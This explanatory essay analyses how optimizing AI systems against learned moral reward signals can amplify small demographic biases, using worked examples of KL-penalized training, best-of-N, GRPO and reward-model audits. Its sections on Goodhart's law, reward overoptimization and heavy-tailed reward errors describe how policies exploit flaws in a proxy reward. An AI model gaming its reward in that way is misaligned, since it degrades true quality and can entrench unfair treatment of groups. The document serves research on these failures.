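# How optimizing against a learned moral reward signal can amplify demographic bias

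## The argument and the terms it uses

Developers often want an AI system to behave well in ways that nobody can write down as a rule. A common approach is to collect human judgments of good and bad behavior, train a model to predict those judgments, and then train the system to behave in the ways that model scores highest. If the model gives slightly lower scores when a case involves a woman instead of a man, or a Black person instead of a white one, optimizing hard for the score may turn that slight difference into a consistent pattern of behavior.

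A *learned moral reward signal* is any trained function that scores actions or texts as better or worse and that someone uses as an objective. The function picks up the biases in its training data. Those biases would have no effect if nobody used the scores, but using the function as an objective lets them influence behavior.

### Three kinds of signal

A *moral classifier* is a model that learns from human moral judgments to label actions as right or wrong, fair or unfair. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained one on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, most of them from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Their system, Delphi, labels "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad, and its labels matched the crowdworkers' on 92.8% of examples not used in training.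 The researchers also used Delphi as an objective for a story generator, selecting the most morally positive of the sentences the generator proposed.

A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number representing how much people would prefer that response. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open-source reward models to score every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or piece of a word) to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. One of the models gave "LOVE" about 4.6 and "massacres" about −9.3. Reward models are not designed specifically to judge morality. The human comparisons used to train them usually mix helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so moral judgment is only part of what they score, and evidence about them applies only partly to an explicitly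 moral signal.

A *goodness probe* is computed from the system's own internal states. As a language model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, at each token after each layer. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights fitted to separate two classes of examples. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) finds a direction for moral versus neutral sentences. It averages the hidden states over each sentence, fits a probe at each of 16 layers, and uses the weights, scaled to length one, as the direction. A goodness probe can be fitted the same way, using good and bad examples instead.

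Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, gave 14 models unfinished sentences such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and measured how strongly the models favored "justified" or "wrong". Adding a single direction to the hidden state at the last token shifted the moral verdict in every model. It also shifted verdicts on manners, prudence and the quality of things. A probe for "good" may therefore detect general approval, of which moral approval is only one part.

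A probe can serve as a training objective, as Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) showed for factual accuracy in *Features as Rewards*. They trained a model against probes on the activations of its own earlier version. When run with the probes, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate. Explicitly moral rewards also exist, though on a small scale. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) trained language models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and added to the game payoff a score from 0 to 4 for the quality of the moral reasoning. Another language model assigned that score, and nobody had checked it against human moral judgments.

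### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose one. The standard way to turn many such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂, it sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

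Here r is the reward. Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts r to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The formula also converts a slight tilt among raters into a difference in reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example in which raters who would have split evenly instead choose one response 53% of the time. A reward model that fits this rate exactly must score that response about 0.12 higher. The example concerns stressed and tired raters, and its numbers are illustrative, but the same arithmetic holds if the tilt comes from a demographic cue.

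The reward model's training loss depends only on differences between the rewards for responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of those rewards leaves the loss unchanged, as Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. Rewards under different prompts therefore need not share a zero point. If the average reward is lower for prompts that mention women, an auditor cannot tell from that alone whether the responses were worse, the reward model has a harmful bias, or only the zero point differs.

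### How systems optimize against a score

The usual training method is reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting too far. Call the system's distribution over responses its policy, π, and the distribution before optimization the *base policy*, π_base. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_base), with y drawn from π.

The second term is the *KL divergence*, the average of log π(y | x) − log π_base(y | x) over responses drawn from the new policy. It measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the base policy. For example, a policy that used to choose evenly between two answers and now gives one of them 90% of the time has moved about 0.37 nats. The KL coefficient λ sets how heavily this movement is penalized, so a smaller λ means stronger optimization. Lambert calls this coefficient β, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and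 Procaccia, 2026) uses β for its inverse, so a larger β means weaker optimization in Lambert and stronger optimization in that paper. The penalty is there because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective". The optimization problem has an exact solution, which reweights the base policy toward high-reward responses.

*Best-of-N* draws N responses from the base policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. It needs no training, and a larger N means stronger optimization. Only the order of the scores affects the choice, so the top response is returned whether it leads by 0.01 or by 10.

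Many recent experiments use GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, where "group" means a batch of responses, not a demographic group. As *Range-GRPO* (2026) describes it, the policy writes several responses to one prompt, and each response gets an advantage: its reward minus the batch average, divided by the batch's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, usually with a KL penalty as well. Because of the division, a tiny difference in reward can produce a full-sized training signal when it is the only difference in the batch. For example, rewards of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 give the same advantages as rewards of 10, 10, 10 and 12. If the responses also differ widely in quality, the tiny difference has little effect on the advantages. A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.

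All of these methods are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the law to a 1984 work by Goodhart. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines the extreme case, overoptimization, as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. Group bias can grow well before that point, because the average response may keep improving while the difference between groups widens.

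### Three ways a group can enter

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, give an example in which several people have a stake in a single chat: Lakisha asks a chatbot to write a reference letter for Emily, who is applying for a job at Harvard. A demographic group can enter such an exchange as

- **the person asking.** Lakisha's name may affect the help she gets. The chatbot may know it from a stored profile even if she never mentions it.
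- **the person judged or affected.** Emily's prospects depend on the letter, as an applicant's do in résumé screening or a loan decision.
- **the voice or subject of the output.** The letter describes a woman in academia, and a story or image might portray a group or speak as one of its members.

Measuring bias in one of these places does not establish it in the others. A cue about the person asking is in the prompt, so it is the same for every candidate response, while a group reference in the output can differ from one candidate to the next. The signal may respond to the two differently.

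Measurements suggest that the direction of a bias can depend on the model and the task. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, given yes-or-no decisions about people, favored younger, female and African-American subjects when the prompt stated these traits. Christian and colleagues, however, found that reward models gave low scores to answers naming Black people and other minorities. These were different models on different tasks, so the contrast is suggestive at best. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) allows a closer comparison because it reports results within single models, with the group always in the role of user. For non-binary user profiles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without its thinking mode) showed a small positive effect on a test of emotional understanding (0.018) and a negative one on emotional management (−0.041). In Qwen3-4B, with thinking, the signs were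 reversed (−0.030 and 0.048).

Whether a bias shows can also depend on the task. Sorokovikova and Eremenko (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, gave language models demographic personas and found negligible differences on exam questions, clearer ones when the model graded a user's answer, and pronounced ones in salary advice. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that models' internal representations of a user's expertise differed by demographic group, often without a corresponding difference in behavior. Goodness probes read a model's internals directly, so a probe could be biased even when the model passes a behavioral audit.

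### The argument in five links

The *group gap*, δ, is the difference in score due only to the demographic group involved. Researchers estimate it with *counterfactual pairs*, two inputs that are identical except for the group they mention or imply, such as "The female patient should schedule a follow-up" and "The male patient should schedule a follow-up." This method is limited because swapping a name does not capture how people from different groups write or which topics they raise, as Eloundou and colleagues note, and because the right answer to some questions, such as medical ones, does depend on the group.

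With these terms, the argument that optimization can amplify demographic bias has five links, each open to testing.

1. **The signal has a group gap.** Tilted labels are one plausible source.

2. **The gap differs among the options the system chooses between.** Suppose the signal takes 0.1 off every response to a woman's question. Best-of-N picks the same response as before, GRPO subtracts the shift along with the batch average, and the KL-penalized optimum stays where it was. A gap matters when it changes which response comes out ahead. In an example from Demir and colleagues, a reward model scores a warm tone higher when the prompt names one group and a direct list higher when it names another, and the policy learns to answer the two differently. Where the system must choose between two people, the gap lies between the options from the start.

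3. **Optimization acts on it.** The base policy has to produce the competing options often enough for selection to work on them, and the gap has to count for something beside everything else the score measures. Under best-of-N, a gap of 0.1 cannot overturn a quality lead of 3. It decides near-ties.

4. **Nothing in training corrects it.** This is perhaps the easiest link to take for granted. Eloundou and colleagues compared OpenAI models before and after reinforcement learning and found harmful gender stereotypes roughly 3 to 12 times *smaller* afterwards. Their measure covered replies to users with different names, and the training did not optimize a purely moral signal, but the result rules out any claim that reinforcement learning always makes group bias worse.

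5. **One policy applied everywhere makes the result systematic.** A thousand human judges have a thousand sets of prejudices, some of which cancel out. A single policy repeats the same tilt in every conversation. Eloundou and colleagues stress that such a bias can reinforce stereotypes in aggregate even if no single user could detect it. The link weakens if people use many systems whose biases point in different directions, and Christian and colleagues did find large differences between reward models trained for similar purposes.

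### Amplification and inheritance

*Amplification* means that a group difference in behavior is larger after optimization than it was in the base policy. Suppose a base policy recommends leniency for 52% of women and 48% of men in otherwise identical cases. If the figures after training are 72% and 68%, the system has become more lenient, but the gap is still four points and has not been amplified. If they are 70% and 30%, the gap has been amplified to 40 points. A biased final model is therefore not by itself evidence for the argument, because the base policy may have been just as biased.

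The definition also covers a base policy that starts with no difference and acquires one during training. Even then, the optimizer is not the source of the bias. Shapira and colleagues, who study flattery of users' false beliefs, argue that optimization pressure can amplify such biases but does not create them, and that they originate in the learned reward.

Other authors use different baselines, so their results are not interchangeable. Zhao and colleagues, whose older work Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review, used the training data as their baseline and found that image classifiers linked gender to activity more strongly than the data did. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk themselves make a theoretical comparison between a policy optimized against a biased reward and one optimized equally hard against a clean reward. This comparison separates the change due to the biased part of the reward from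 the change due to optimization in general. Before-and-after figures don't separate the two.

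## Theory: what optimization does to a small group gap

How much a group gap changes behavior depends on the optimization method and how strongly it is applied. For an ideal optimizer, the change can be calculated exactly from the scores, the base policy and the strength of optimization. Real training only approximates this optimizer, so the results are predictions about trained systems rather than measurements.

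### The optimum under a KL penalty

Fix a prompt and consider every response the system could give. KL-penalized training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_base(y)),

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier c for the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

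r(y) − λ (log(π(y) / π_base(y)) + 1) + c = 0,

and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z.

Z is the sum of π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) over all responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To confirm that π* maximizes the objective, Shapira and colleagues rewrite the objective, for any policy π, as λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is fixed, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

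Z drops out when we compare two responses:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_base(y₁) / π_base(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / λ).

If the responses differ only in which group they favor, their rewards differ by the group gap δ, and optimization multiplies the odds by exp(δ/λ). Suppose a system must recommend one of two equally qualified candidates, a man and a woman, for a scholarship. The base policy picks the man half the time, and the signal scores recommending him 0.1 higher than recommending the woman.

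| λ | Odds multiplied by | Man recommended | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.3% | 0.65 |

The signal is equally biased in all three rows, and only λ changes. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) write in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and that a coefficient as low as 0.001 effectively leaves a single answer.

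A penalty for drifting from the base policy does little to stop this because the choice between two candidates is a single yes-or-no feature of the response. Going from an even split to complete certainty increases the divergence from the base policy by log 2, or 0.69 nats, however long the recommendation is. At λ = 0.02, the optimal policy gains about 0.049 in expected reward and incurs a penalty of about 0.013.

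The effect of a gap δ depends only on the ratio δ/λ. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten, so a gap of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing λ and the scale of the scores.

### Many responses for each group

A system usually has many ways to recommend each candidate, and some score higher than others. Shapira and colleagues proved results that cover this case. They wrote them for flattery, but the proofs work for any bounded feature g of a response. With λ in place of their β, the main theorem is

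E_π*[g] − E_base[g] = Cov_base(g, exp(r/λ)) / Z.

The proof starts with the average of g under the optimal policy, which is the base policy's average of g · exp(r/λ), divided by Z. Since Z is the base policy's average of exp(r/λ), subtracting the base policy's average of g leaves the covariance of g and exp(r/λ) under the base policy, divided by Z. Optimization therefore makes a feature more common if the feature is positively correlated with exp(r/λ) among the base policy's responses.

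To apply this to groups, let g be 1 when a response favors group A and 0 when it favors group B. Let p be A's share under the base policy, and let m_A and m_B be the averages of exp(r/λ) among the responses favoring each group. The theorem then becomes the two-group corollary:

change in A's share = p(1 − p)(m_A − m_B) / Z.

Equivalently, optimization multiplies A's odds by m_A / m_B. If A's score distribution is B's shifted up by δ, this ratio is again exactly exp(δ/λ). Differences in quality within each group cancel out of the ratio, however large they are.

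Variation in quality still matters, because the more scores vary, the further a given λ moves the policy from the base policy. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the optimal policy sits about s²/(2λ²) nats from the base policy. A developer who allows K nats therefore ends up with a λ of about s/√(2K), and A's odds grow by a factor of about exp((δ/s)√(2K)). With a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, A's share rises from 50% to about 60% at 2 nats, 71% at 10 nats and 88% at 50 nats.

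When optimization is weak, the corollary simplifies to a change in A's share of about p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward, divided by λ. For the scholarship example at λ = 1, that is 0.25 × 0.1, or 2.5 percentage points, which agrees with the table. In Shapira and colleagues' tests on flattery, the sign of the average gap predicted which way behavior moved.

A rise in A's share does not always amplify the group difference. Suppose the base policy recommends the man only 40% of the time and the signal again favors him by 0.1. At λ = 0.2 his share rises to 52%, and the difference between the candidates shrinks from 20 points against him to about 5 in his favor. At λ = 0.1 his share rises to 64%, and the difference grows to 29 points in his favor. A biased signal can therefore offset a biased base policy at one strength of optimization and overshoot at another.

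### Best-of-N amplifies more slowly

For best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues replace the reward with its rank. Let U(y) be the probability that a fresh response from the base policy scores no higher than y. A given response wins if the other N − 1 responses all score lower, which happens with probability U(y)^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner. Assuming that exact ties never happen,

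E_best-of-N[g] − E_base[g] = N · Cov_base(g, U^(N−1)).

This describes the actual sampling procedure, whereas the KL formula describes an optimum that training may not reach.

Suppose the scores for each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, A's average is higher by δ = 0.2, and the base policy favors each group equally often. If the winning response has score t, measured from the midpoint between the two averages, the odds that it favors A are the height of A's curve at t divided by the height of B's, which equals exp(δt). The best of 16 draws scores about 1.77 on average, the best of 1,000 about 3.24 and the best of a million about 4.86. At those scores, the winner favors A roughly 59%, 66% and 73% of the time.

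That is slow growth for a lot of sampling. Reaching 99% would take a winning score of about 23 standard deviations and more than 10¹⁰⁰ samples.

A small gap has a much larger effect when the responses are otherwise equal. If every A response beats every B response by even a tiny amount, best-of-N returns a B response only when all the samples are B. A's share is then 75% with two samples and 97% with five. The effect of best-of-N therefore depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of everything else in the score. A signal that clearly separates good responses from bad ones on most prompts could still select almost entirely by group on prompts where it scores the responses as nearly equal in quality.

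### When the average gap misleads

So far A's scores have had the same shape as B's. If they don't, the group with the lower average can win.

Optimization can favor the group whose scores vary more, even if its average score is lower. For normally distributed scores, the logarithm of m_A is A's mean divided by λ, plus A's variance divided by 2λ², and the same formula holds for B. Suppose A's scores have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, while B's have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Optimization then multiplies A's odds by exp(0.2/λ − 0.22/λ²). Starting from an even split, A's share rises to 51% at λ = 2, but falls to 38% at λ = 0.5 and to 6% at λ = 0.25. Best-of-N with many samples also favors B, since responses favoring B make up about 71% of those scoring above 3. A reward model that saw few comparisons involving one group might score that group's responses more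 erratically, which would produce this difference in spread.

A few unusual responses can have the same effect. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which group A's responses always score 1, while group B's usually score 0 and occasionally score very high. For example, suppose 99% of B's responses score 0 and 1% score 10, for an average of only 0.1. Starting from an even split, weak optimization (λ = 5) raises A's share to about 53%, but stronger optimization (λ = 1) reduces it to about 1%.

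The gap in average reward that raters create can also mislead an auditor about which group optimization will favor. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly and data are unlimited, this gap equals the average log-odds that raters prefer an A response to a B response. They also show that one group can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. For example, suppose 95% of A responses each beat any B response 60% of the time, and the other 5% win only once in 10,000 comparisons. A wins 57% of comparisons overall, but its average reward is about 0.08 lower. At λ = 1, the optimal policy still raises A's share from 50% to 59%, because optimization drops the few terrible A responses and keeps the many slightly favored ones.

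The extreme version of this problem arises when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding a high value falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true utility plus an error. It proves that if the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy in KL divergence. Such a policy can raise the probability of scoring above some very high value t to about c/t. This adds about c to the average reward however large t is, while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows. If the extreme scores come from errors, true utility need not improve.

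A policy built that way changes only a small share of responses, so it would barely move the overall balance between groups. But if a rule accepts only very high scores and one group's scores have a sufficiently heavier upper tail, that group will account for almost all the accepted responses at a high enough threshold, whatever the averages are.

The evidence on actual reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the rewards were approximately normally distributed. Results for random strings of tokens were more ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards, and estimated that using the best string in 1% of responses would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They caution that light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed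 errors.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, then true utility grows without limit as λ approaches zero. They doubt that independence holds in practice. Even if it did, the result would not protect any group. When the score distributions have the same shape, exp(δ/λ) also grows without limit, so a policy could give better and better responses while favoring one group almost every time.

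A bounded reward cannot have heavy tails. A moral classifier that outputs a probability between 0 and 1 gives a bounded reward, so a difference in its scores can multiply the odds by at most exp(1/λ). At λ = 0.1, that limit is still about 22,000.

### When nothing is amplified

Adding a constant to every response's score under one prompt has no effect, because it multiplies each exp(r/λ) and Z in the reweighting formula by the same factor.

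When the group appears in the prompt, what matters is how much the reward difference between two answers changes with the group. Suppose the signal scores a warm answer 0.05 above a direct one when a woman asks and 0.05 below it when a man asks. At λ = 0.05, starting from an even split, the optimal policy gives the warm answer to 73% of women and 27% of men. Adding the same bonus to every answer when a man asks would not change these figures. Demir and colleagues found that Skywork, the reward model they used, gives the same response a higher reward under white and male prompts, and that this bonus is larger for responses the policy wrote under those prompts. Only the extra bonus for those responses affects the optimal policy, because the part that all responses share cancels.

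The constant cancels only if the system compares responses to the same prompt. If a developer scores each applicant under a separate prompt and then ranks the applicants by score, the constant remains in the scores being ranked.

Optimization also has no effect if the base policy never varies. In the two-group corollary, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the base policy splits evenly, about 0.01 when it favors A 1% of the time, and zero when it always does the same thing. Shapira and colleagues similarly note that a model that is confident in its answer whatever the user believes has almost no flattering responses to amplify.

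A small base share, however, protects less against amplification than a share of zero. If A's base share is 1% and the signal favors A by 0.1, the optimal policy raises the share to 2.7% at λ = 0.1 and to 99.6% at λ = 0.01. Actual training might never get that far, because it can only reinforce responses it samples. With a 1% chance per response, about 92% of batches of eight contain no A response.

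If the rewards are equal, a skewed base policy stays skewed. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that lowering λ does not make the rarer response more common in that case.

### How GRPO enlarges near-ties

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that if a batch has only two responses, GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, however small, because it divides by the standard deviation.

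Larger batches reduce this effect by an amount that depends on how much else varies among the responses. Suppose half the responses in a large batch favor A, half favor B, and those favoring A score 0.1 higher on average. If quality within each half has a standard deviation of 1, the average advantage of the A responses is about 0.1 higher than that of the B responses. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the difference is 1.4, and if quality doesn't vary at all, it is 2. The push toward A is therefore about twenty times as strong in the last case as in the first, although the signal is equally biased in both.

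Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation acts roughly like multiplying λ by that standard deviation, though not exactly, because the standard deviation changes as the policy does. With a nominal λ of 0.1, a prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05 gets an effective λ of about 0.005. A single training run therefore optimizes hardest on the prompts where rewards differ least between responses, which are also the prompts where a group gap is most likely to decide the outcome.

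*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) examines a similar case in recommender systems. Its reward is the fraction of people who named a recommended item. If one list in a batch contains an item that only one of 40 people named, and the other lists score nothing, that list gets the same advantage as it would if all 40 had named the item. One training run with this reward diverged, but another, with a control on length, trained normally. The paper describes the result as a worst case, not a typical outcome.

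Random noise also grows when rewards are nearly tied. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error in GRPO's training updates has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) omit the division for this reason in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. Much of the noise cancels over a long run because its direction varies between batches, whereas a group gap pushes the updates the same way each time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same distinction for raters, whose independent errors average out as the dataset grows while a persistent shift in one direction remains.

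### Dividing a fixed resource

When a system divides something between groups, such as a budget or a stock of medicine, the shape of the objective can matter much more than the size of the bias.

Suppose the signal values benefits to group A 1% more than benefits to group B, and let a be A's share of the budget. If benefits are proportional to spending, the system maximizes

1.01a + 1.00(1 − a).

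Each unit moved from B to A raises the total, so the best choice is a = 1. Group A gets everything. Now suppose returns diminish, with benefits growing as the logarithm of spending. The system maximizes

1.01 log a + 1.00 log(1 − a),

and the best choice is a = 1.01/2.01. Group A gets 50.25%.

The split can also fall between these two cases. If benefits grow as spending to the power k, the best ratio of A's share of spending to B's is 1.01^(1/(1−k)). Square-root returns (k = 0.5) give A 50.5%, k = 0.9 gives it 52.5%, and k = 0.99 gives it 73%. The curvature of the returns plays the same role as λ. As it approaches zero, a 1% preference for A shifts nearly all the spending to A.

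Linear objectives normally have all-or-nothing solutions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* shows that a policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. The achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and its corners correspond to policies that never randomize. A linear function on such a solid always reaches its maximum at a corner. Adding a KL penalty makes the objective nonlinear, so the optimum can lie inside the solid, where policies do randomize.

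The linear example is extreme partly because every unit of spending does the same amount of good. Suppose instead that the system awards places one at a time, each time choosing between one person from each group, and that each person's benefit is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Weighting A's benefits 1% more gives A about 50.5% of the places, even though the objective is still linear. The benefits in most pairs differ by far more than 1%, so the extra weight changes the choice only in close cases.

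### Reward overoptimization

The best-known theory of optimizing against a learned reward concerns overall quality, not differences between groups. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models on its choices, and optimized policies against those models. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, gold reward first rises as the square root of the KL divergence and then declines. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* adds that the effect was less pronounced with larger reward models and more training data.

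*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that true reward dropped in 19.3% of its experiments, which used small simulated environments such as grids and trees. The paper explains the drop geometrically. While a policy can move freely, following a roughly correct proxy raises true reward. Once the policy reaches the boundary of the set of possible policies, it can only move along that boundary, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower true reward. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews results for methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In those results, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

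*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* explains the square root. It assumes that the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For any positive number t, a policy K nats from the base policy can then gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 in expected reward. Minimizing this bound over t gives σ√(2K). The paper also proves that the amount of preference data limits the achievable gain, which grows roughly like √(min(log M, K)) with M comparisons. In its experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters, this law explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

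The ceiling gives a rough idea of how much group bias can develop before quality suffers. If every comparison is informative about every prompt, which is the most favorable assumption, a developer with 300,000 comparisons could optimize to roughly 12.6 nats (the natural logarithm of 300,000) before running out of useful information. By the formula for normally distributed scores, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations would by then have turned an even split into 73% to 27%. A developer who monitored only average quality and stopped when it leveled off would not detect this shift.

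### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens to minority opinions when the reward model is perfectly accurate. If 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% prefer another, the first has a slightly higher reward, and a policy that maximizes reward without any penalty always chooses that response.

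With a KL penalty, the outcome depends on the penalty's weight λ and the base policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 51–49 split among raters corresponds to a reward difference of 0.04. If the base policy gives both responses equally often, the optimal policy reproduces the raters' split only at λ = 1. It gives the majority's response 60% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 88% at λ = 0.02.

An uneven base policy distorts the result even at λ = 1, because the optimal odds are then the base policy's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. If the base policy and the raters each favor recommending the man by 70 to 30, the optimal policy recommends him 84% of the time. If the base policy gives a response zero probability, so does the optimal policy, whatever the raters prefer. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. They found that, for many pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the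 base policy gave nearly all of the probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, since longer responses have lower probabilities.

In this work, minorities are people who hold a less common opinion, not demographic groups. The result is relevant to demographic bias when the two overlap, for example when most raters come from one group and prefer answers that suit it.

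Researchers disagree about what causes collapse. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, which carries over the base policy's imbalances. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing expected reward and argues that the KL penalty only opposes the pressure toward collapse. The odds formula is consistent with both explanations because it contains one factor from the base policy and another from the reward. Which factor dominates depends on λ, with a large λ preserving the base policy's imbalances and a small λ magnifying those in the reward signal.

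A real language model may not be able to represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes this situation for rewards of 0 or 1. Its qualitative prediction is that when λ is small enough, any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the base policy, and the best policies the model can represent tend to concentrate on a few high-reward responses. If this carries over to graded moral scores, a trained policy could be more lopsided than exp(δ/λ) implies, while a run that stops early would be less so.

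## Audits of reward models for group bias

Auditing a reward model takes much less compute than training a system against it, because an auditor usually just has to score counterfactual pairs, which differ only in a demographic cue, and compare the results. How a score difference affects optimization depends on where the cue appears.

Suppose a reward model scores a good answer 2.0 and a poor answer 1.0 when a user writes in mainstream American English. Another user asks the same question in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. If the scores become 1.5 and 0.5, there is a *gap between prompts*, but the good answer still leads by 1.0, so optimization has the same effect for both users. If the scores become 1.2 and 1.3, the reward model is *less accurate* for the second user, and optimization favors the poor answer. The dialect of the answer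 can also affect its score. If the good answer scores 2.0 in mainstream English and 1.7 in AAL for the same prompt, there is a *gap between responses*, and optimization directly favors the mainstream English version.

### Gaps between responses

In the single-token study by Christian and colleagues, every answer responds to the same question, so the differences in score do not cancel. The ten reward models have vocabularies of roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. When the question was what the greatest thing ever is, one Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score of any token, below "jihadists" and almost every fragment of computer code. A Gemma-based model gave "blacks" a score of −9.25, about 2.8 standard deviations below the average token.

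Neither word is a sensible answer to the question, so a low score alone proves little. Comparing the models' rankings with human rankings is more informative. Christian and colleagues collected 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia and pick the one they rank higher. Out of roughly 7,500 items, visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors were not a representative sample. The comparison also does not measure δ, because it compares how models and people rank the same group rather than how models score different groups.

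Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training may teach a reward model to mark down identity terms themselves, if those terms appear mostly in responses that raters reject as harmful. Hate-speech detectors have made a similar mistake with words such as "Muslim" and "mosque". The models' treatment of sex fits this explanation, since they ranked "Human sexual activity" 5,913th and people ranked it 45th. An automated search for low-scoring short answers also fits, since it found "Jews" both for the greatest thing ever and for the worst thing ever. A reward model that had learned hostility toward Jews would presumably give the word a high score on the second question. Low scores on both look more like avoidance, and a system optimized against such a reward model might leave groups out rather than disparage them. This explanation remains a conjecture, because developers document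 their training data too poorly for anyone to test it.

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on public comparison data, then compared their scores for two responses that were identical except that one began with "I am a woman." and the other with "I am a man." One model, based on Llama 2 7B and trained on comparisons from a Reddit forum for legal advice, scored the woman's version higher 90% of the time. Responses beginning with "I am black." scored higher than those beginning with "I am white." 79% of the time.

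Those win rates do not show the size of the gap, because the responses are tied in every other respect. A second test added the prefixes to replies of different quality. Without any prefix, the model picked the reply with more upvotes 79% of the time. When the better reply began with "I am a man." and the worse one with "I am a woman.", accuracy fell to about 70%. With the prefixes swapped, it rose to about 85%. The prefix therefore changed a minority of the choices, much as a small gap decides near-ties under best-of-N. The effect was larger on a forum about human resources, where accuracy fell to 47%, slightly worse than guessing, when the better reply had the man's prefix and the worse one had the woman's.

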